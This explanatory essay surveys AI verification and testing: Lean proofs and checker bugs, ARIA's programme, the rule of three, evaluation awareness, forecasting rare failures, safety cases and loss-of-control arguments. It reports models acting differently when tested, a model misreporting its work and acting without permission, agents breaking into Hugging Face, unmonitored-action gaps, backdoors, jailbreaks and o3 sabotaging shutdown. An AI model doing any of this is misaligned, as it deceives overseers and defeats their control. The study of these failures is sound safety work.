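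Line counts exaggerate the gain, because AI writes long-winded proofs. Hales mentions a proof about spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from 500,000 lines to about 200,000 after pruning. The eleven-day figure also leaves out the cost of computing. Still, the change has reached people without a laboratory's backing. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

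On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, about 85 times the length of the original seL4 proof, without a conventional paper.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed a day later and certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which specialists had already vetted. Lean's own checker then accepted the proof, as did several others written by different people in different programming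 languages.

As of December, there was still no complete account for human readers in a journal, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims.

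The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, but people have accepted it because much simpler programs checked every step. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to use an untrusted AI in this way, and in mathematics the arrangement now works at a scale that few people expected in 2023. One can no longer plausibly object that the proofs would be too long to find or check, at least for theorems about mathematical objects.

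### Bugs in the checker

No intelligence can prove a falsehood in sound logic, as Tegmark and Omohundro pointed out, but Lean's checker, like the network verifiers, can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in its core checker.

Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, acknowledged in its notice *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) that a malicious program could use a bug in Lean's kernel to get any statement accepted, even when the user ran the recommended comparison tool. The developers released a fix within an hour of the report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

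The usual remedy is to run several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that different versions are unlikely to share a bug. A second checker, nanoda, did not have the Lean bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and a different bug in nanoda. For the Riemann proof, bugs in so many checkers are very unlikely to coincide by accident, and two of the checkers have been proven, relative to set theory, unable to accept a false result. Gatekeeping is harder, because a capable and hostile AI might deliberately search for such combinations of bugs.

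### An AI-written program under attack

AI can now also prove things about software. *lean-zip* is a version of zlib, a widely used file-compression library. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built it with Claude Code in about two months and 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Its main theorem states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, told an audience in March that nobody had expected this to be possible yet (*Lean*, 2026).

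*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The experimenter deleted the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent attacking the program would not learn that it was verified and give up early. The agent then ran *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. About 105 million runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, a very good result for software of this type.

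It did find two faults elsewhere:

- Nobody had proven anything about the part that reads an archive's header. A file of 156 bytes that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program demand that much memory and crash.
- The other fault was in the Lean runtime, C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the computer can hold in one unit of memory, the sum wraps round to 23. The program reserves 23 bytes and may then write far past the end of them.

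Both faults fit the pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found in 2017, before AI wrote any of the proofs. The same account describes a 2011 study in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a verified compiler, but none in its verified optimisation stages.

### Choosing what to prove

The main theorem about lean-zip would also be true of a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged. lean-zip does compress files, and it passed zlib's test suite, but the theorem alone does not establish that it compresses anything. The theorem also does not cover archives that lean-zip did not compress, which are what an attacker would send. To prove more, someone has to notice which properties are missing and specify them.

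Even in mathematics, it can be hard to check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure of the statement, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have done so.

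The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case. Its statement fits on one line, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* points out, and other people had added it to Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed.

The false version of Fermat's theorem would soon have come to light, because nobody could have proven it. A software specification is more likely to be too weak, which makes the proof easier and the mistake harder to notice. For example, the company Runtime Verification rewrote a Linux component in the programming language Rust and proved that, for every input, it either returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever, and never does anything undefined. This excludes a dangerous class of bugs, but a component that hung on every input would also satisfy the specification.

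Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a trusted proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases. He is right as long as someone else writes the specification, since an AI that writes its own can choose one that is easy to meet. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the British research programme of that name, Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

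The available benchmarks don't measure whether an AI can find the right statement to prove for a real system, such as a hospital's records system. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* sets hard problems whose statements mostly use existing Mathlib definitions, and it prefers problems with a known informal solution. A high score would show that an AI can prove a statement it is given.

Companies are trying to sell verified software. Cade Metz of The New York Times reports that &Truth, a start-up co-founded by the Stanford professor Clark Barrett, hopes to take hours or days to verify programs that take experts years. Another start-up, Axiom, is worth $1.6 billion, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Its latest achievement was to translate a 7,654-page mathematical reference work into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is impressive, but it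 didn't involve deciding what a customer's software should do. Established companies have chosen to verify software with clear requirements. Microsoft, for instance, has used Lean to verify algorithms in its cryptography library, SymCrypt, according to Lean FRO. Metz notes that before an application can be verified, someone must specify how it should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything users will do with it.

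### ARIA's change of course

The British agency ARIA set out to test guaranteed safe AI directly through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to use such demonstrations to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. One strand would build modelling and proof tools, a second would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems such as power grids.

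In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help, and thought he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA redirected the £18 million intended for this work, nearly a third of the budget, to the tools.

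ARIA then shifted the applications strand to cybersecurity and dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, though it let existing projects finish. For one of these, researchers had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." In May 2026 Ammann, who had since succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

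The new direction is close to what HACMS did. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann cites HACMS to show that verified components can withstand attack. The old obstacle was that the effort grew too quickly with the size of the system, and Ammann hopes AI will remove it. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, now runs ARIA.

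This is a political retreat for guaranteed safe AI. ARIA now expects dangerous models to be openly available, so people could use them without any gatekeeper. But it cancelled the machine-learning work because other developers were advancing so fast, not because a proof or a world model had failed. By also cancelling the next round of physical projects, it gave up its best chance to find out whether the guarantees hold outside software, so the case for gatekeepers in laboratories and power grids is about as untested as it was in 2024.

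ARIA is also describing its own decisions, and it has an interest in presenting a change of plan as a response to progress. Its 2026 funding call should produce more independent evidence, because the call funds some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. One open question Ammann lists is how quickly AI-assisted proof can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.

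## What testing can establish

Nobody has a proof that covers a whole general-purpose language model, so developers rely on tests when deciding whether to release one. If a system passes every test, statisticians can calculate how much that reveals about its failure rate. The calculation depends on two assumptions, which hold fairly well for driverless cars but badly for chatbots.

### The rule of three

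Suppose a system fails in an unknown fraction p of its uses, and a tester runs it n times. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten passes are weak evidence, because a system that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten tests, though only a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred.

By convention, the tester rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

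(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A service that handles a million requests a day and fails on 0.1% of them fails a thousand times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

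In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. About 1.09 people die in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the company would need about 435 million miles.

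People who know the subject well can misjudge smaller numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. "Probably" is accurate, but a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

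### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the total would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But most crashes aren't fatal, and researchers can measure the rate of more common events over far fewer miles.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with benchmarks built from state mileage figures and police reports. According to a summary on the website Human Progress, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with reported injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The reductions were 92% for crashes involving pedestrians and 82% for those involving cyclists.

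The same distance provides very little direct evidence about deaths. At the national rate, we would expect about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a driver no safer than average would have a 54% chance of driving that far without a death. A large fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but that is an inference from injury crashes to fatal ones.

Waymo has an interest in these results, so an independent check is valuable. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human-driven miles in the same four cities (about 50 million and 222 billion miles respectively). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo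 surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 35% below it in San Francisco, but above it in Austin. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent rules about which crashes are reportable.

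The comparison also took a lot of work. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage but other companies don't, so nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, so the researchers had to adjust for the difference in reporting.

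Despite these complications, operating experience supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the areas studied. The evidence is good because crashes are easy to count, human drivers provide a baseline, and the cars keep doing the same job on much the same streets. It is weaker for new cities, as Austin suggests, and for later versions of the software.

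### Independent trials and unchanged conditions

A developer who runs 3,000 test questions on a chatbot and sees no failures might apply the rule of three and claim a failure rate below 0.1%. But if the questions are 30 originals, each reworded in 100 ways, the results are unlikely to be independent. In the worst case they count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10%.

Failures after release are even less independent, because people look for them. Someone who finds a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards can reuse it and post it online. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it in 2022, but users got round its safeguards within a day, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. They also describe an extreme case in which someone plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Cryptographic techniques can make the trigger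 very hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know it, so even a huge number of ordinary tests would not reveal it.

The assumption that conditions will stay the same can fail even when nobody intends harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who start driving more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. Conditions change faster for a general-purpose model because people keep finding new tasks for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself, so they advise developers to assume that conditions will change. This advice is sensible, but developers still cannot calculate next year's failure rate from the rate on last year's requests.

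### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software designed to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A language model can end up doing something similar without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a lot of text about AI testing and many tests look artificial. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

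In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's model o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its user. In their tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and when the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, which makes the 0.4% hard to apply to ordinary use.

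If a model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those, only (1 − a)n of the n trials are informative, and the rule-of-three bound rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − a)n). With 3,000 clean trials and 90% recognised, the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, more tests of the same kind add no information. The tester also has to estimate a, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

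OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the people and programs that monitor it. Without that precaution, a low measured rate of test recognition might mean only that the model had stopped writing about it.

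### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

Under the rule of three, every test without a failure counts the same, even though a model that refuses a dangerous request may have come very close to answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Jones and colleagues define a question's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This may be one in ten thousand for a question that the model seems always to refuse. Researchers can estimate it by asking the question many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

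Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities tends to grow with the number of questions, with its negative logarithm shrinking by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold increase. Suppose the top 1% of questions have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top 0.01% and 10⁻¹ for the top 0.001%. A developer who tested 1,000 questions, the riskiest of which had about a one-in-10,000 chance of working, would predict that 100,000 questions will include one that works about one time in ten.

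In practice, the method fits a straight line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities and extends it. The main experiments concerned instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close.

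The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, so if both overall figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, so such an error was often small in absolute terms. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give a developer false confidence. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

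Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, sampling complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one question would work more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by an average of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to how it would act as an agent.

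A model can be risky in use even if no single question is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 questions has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. A developer who looks only for questions that reliably break the safeguards would miss this risk.

The method is a clear improvement on counting passes, but it accounts only for the larger number of questions a model gets in use. Jones and colleagues assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions, though they acknowledge that real attackers will adapt. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Deployed models handle billions of questions a day, and nobody has checked whether the straight-line trend holds that far.

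### The case for testing

Most researchers who rely on testing don't claim that it provides a guarantee. They argue that it is the most useful thing anyone can do with existing models, which verifiers can't yet handle. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Companies will therefore keep using learned systems for those tasks, and someone has to deal with their risks. This is a good objection to replacing all learned systems with verified code, but a weaker one to putting a gatekeeper around them.

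Testers can also work without a complete specification. Hatfield-Dodds's testing library, Hypothesis, uses *property-based testing*. A programmer states one thing that should always be true, for example that sorting a list never changes its length, and the library searches for inputs that violate it. Someone still has to think of the property, but open-ended use of a system can reveal failures that nobody had thought of.

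In 2026, OpenAI employees had limited access to a model trained to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The episode was a success for gradual deployment, as the company says, but it is equally good evidence that passing the earlier tests had not established that the model was safe to use.

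Internal testing also led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (Wall Street Journal, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Nobody has a formal definition of either fault that a verifier could use, but the testers only had to compare the two models on the same tasks to find that the new one did worse.

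Developers can learn from failures only if someone notices them and the first ones are small enough to survive. Waymo could improve its cars after minor collisions, and OpenAI could withdraw a model that a limited group was using. Developers can't rely on this process if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe or if a model can hide its failures. People therefore tend to find the empirical case more convincing if they expect a long series of small warnings than if they fear a sudden disaster.

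### Bridges and theory

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testers can find dangerous behaviour, which developers can then correct. But they object that finding none doesn't provide a rigorous, quantified guarantee of safety, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They also argue that tests are badly suited to ruling out that a system behaves well only while someone is evaluating it.

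They compare AI with nineteenth-century bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they write, before a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to have a comparable theory before building anything that could cause a catastrophe.

The comparison with bridges supports theory more than it supports proof. Engineers who calculate the load on a bridge use measurements of how steel behaves, add a margin for what they don't know, and inspect the bridge after it opens. Better materials and stricter rules also helped make bridges safer. Bridge engineers could work out which forces act on a beam, but nobody has an equivalent theory of what a trained network will do.

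However, Dalrymple and colleagues also describe ways to get stronger bounds from empirical work, such as adversarial testing, simulations with randomly varied conditions, and a better theory of how networks generalise from their training data. They write that a developer could support a quantified safety claim with empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both.

### Safety cases

Engineers in several dangerous industries already combine proof and testing in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides that into narrower claims, and supports each with evidence, such as a proof, test results or monitoring records. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way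 for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

Combining safeguards and testing each one separately can support a strong safety claim with relatively few tests. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in none of 3,000 test tasks, so by the rule of three, its sabotage rate is below 0.1%. A separate monitor catches all of 300 planted attempts, so it misses fewer than 1%. If the two results are independent, unnoticed sabotage occurs in fewer than one task in 100,000. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Testing the combined system directly would take about 300,000 clean trials to reach the same bound at 95% confidence.

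However, this result depends on the two bounds being independent. A model that recognises tests could make both wrong, because it could behave well in all 3,000 tasks and make real attempts that are subtler than the planted ones.

Apollo Research has published the outline of an argument of this kind. In November 2026 it agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan. OpenAI describes the assessment as complementing its own safety cases, and the four claims that Apollo will examine have the structure of one:

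1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and adversarial probing do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while employees were using them.
4. If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo can assess the first claim by examining training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. For example, if a flawed training exercise rewarded cheating, the assessors may be able to find that exercise without waiting for the model to cheat again. The evidence for the second claim comes from tests, so evaluation awareness weakens it. The evidence for the third comes from real work, which a model is less likely to treat as a test, but it depends on monitors having noticed any attempt.

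The fourth claim supports the two before it. If a model could plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its reasoning, a clean set of tests and a clean operating record would both be much weaker evidence. Only the first claim would remain largely intact if the fourth were false. Writing the argument down makes this kind of weakness easier to find. *Safetycases explained how to argue an AI is safe* recommends drafting safety cases even before anyone can complete one, because a draft exposes gaps and assumptions that researchers can then work on.

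Apollo plans to publish two reports and to include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even when that is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions, though readers will have to take some of them on trust.

### Safety cases before training

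OpenAI began to move in this direction in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. The company expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

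OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. *Reinforcement learning* is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

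The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The document has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

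The dissenting report is a good idea, because people who have spent months on a model will have trouble finding the flaws in their own argument for it. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI's guidelines say that auditors should have enough access to verify the safety case, but how much that helps will depend on who the auditors are and what they may publish.

OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from the training environment, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Later that month, the safety organisations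 METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as an established process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that every model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It also states that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other outside assessors. Zvi welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside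 evaluators the same access as employees.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

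The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. It would also measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

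## Evidence for loss of control: arguments, forecasts, experiments and incidents

OpenAI's safety cases are mainly about one danger, that a model works against its developers and they can't stop it. Long before any AI agent had broken into a company, people argued that this could happen, and the evidence that the worst outcomes could happen is still mostly argument.

### Four premises

Most versions of the argument need four premises:

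1. *Capability.* Developers will build AI systems that can carry out long plans and outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research and persuasion.
2. *Unintended goals.* Some of these systems will pursue goals that their developers did not intend, because training rewards whatever scores well.
3. *Resistance to correction.* A system with such a goal will tend to avoid shutdown and retraining, since either would stop it from reaching the goal.
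4. *Failure of response.* People will not notice the problem and stop it before the damage is permanent.

Direct evidence now shows that AI systems are highly capable in some of these fields and sometimes act in ways their developers didn't intend. The evidence for resistance comes mainly from staged experiments. Nobody has seen an AI system do lasting damage on a catastrophic scale, so the fourth premise is an inference from smaller failures.

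Omohundro gave an early version of the third premise in 2008. He argued that a machine built only to win at chess would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win while it is off. By the same reasoning, a system with almost any goal would have a reason to gather money and computing power. The argument applies to an ideally consistent planner, which training may not produce.

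In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split a similar argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps held. He gave 65% to such systems being feasible by 2070, 80% to there being strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked worth deploying. He gave 65% to some unsafe systems seeking power in highly damaging ways, 40% to this permanently disempowering humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to over 10%. Because the probabilities are multiplied, disagreements about the steps compound, so someone who gives every step 90% gets 53% and someone who gives every step 30% gets 0.07%.

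Critics mostly dispute the fourth premise. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to keep up. For example, a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from an ordinary security breach but not from an existential one.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that AI depends on people for mines, power plants and chip factories, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve us. They add that automating all of this would take a long time and that people could intervene at each major step. This is a good argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against loss of control, because agents on hijacked computers can depend on people who don't know they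 are supplying them.

### What experts predict

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% responded, giving 2,778 replies. The survey asked some respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad.

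One version of the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer to it was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely from one particular cause than from all causes combined, so many of these answers can't be carefully worked-out estimates. The low response rate is also a problem if worried researchers were more willing to reply.

The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from a tournament in 2022, in which 169 people exchanged arguments over several months. The median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe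 from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Hindustan Times article *'Significant loss of control'*.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory for predicting it, so Narayanan and Kapoor share Müller and Spielkamp's objection to the figures.

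Relying on forecasters with a good record doesn't solve this, because they earned that record on fairly common events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, when the true chance of each is 0.01%. Almost certainly, none will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of seeing none even if the 1% forecasts were right, so the result is only weak evidence against the forecaster.

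The Forecasting Research Institute's own later work supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Participants whose near-term forecasts were more accurate did not hold clearly different views about the long term. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI fell from a few per cent to less than one in ten million when people had to answer in odds and saw examples of rare events.

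But governments have to judge the risk even if they refuse to put a number on it. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small, and it has no past cases or theory to support that either. Some decisions also don't need a precise figure. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times the limit of one in 10 million that Price suggested. That comparison holds only if 0.38% is roughly right, and the public survey shows how much estimates of small probabilities can change. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against costly restrictions that make sense only if the risk is high, but much weaker against measures such as incident reporting, which would be worth having even if the risk is low.

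### Staged deception and shutdown

Researchers can gather evidence on the third premise by putting models in situations where deceiving or disobeying people could help them achieve a goal. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When it was also told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

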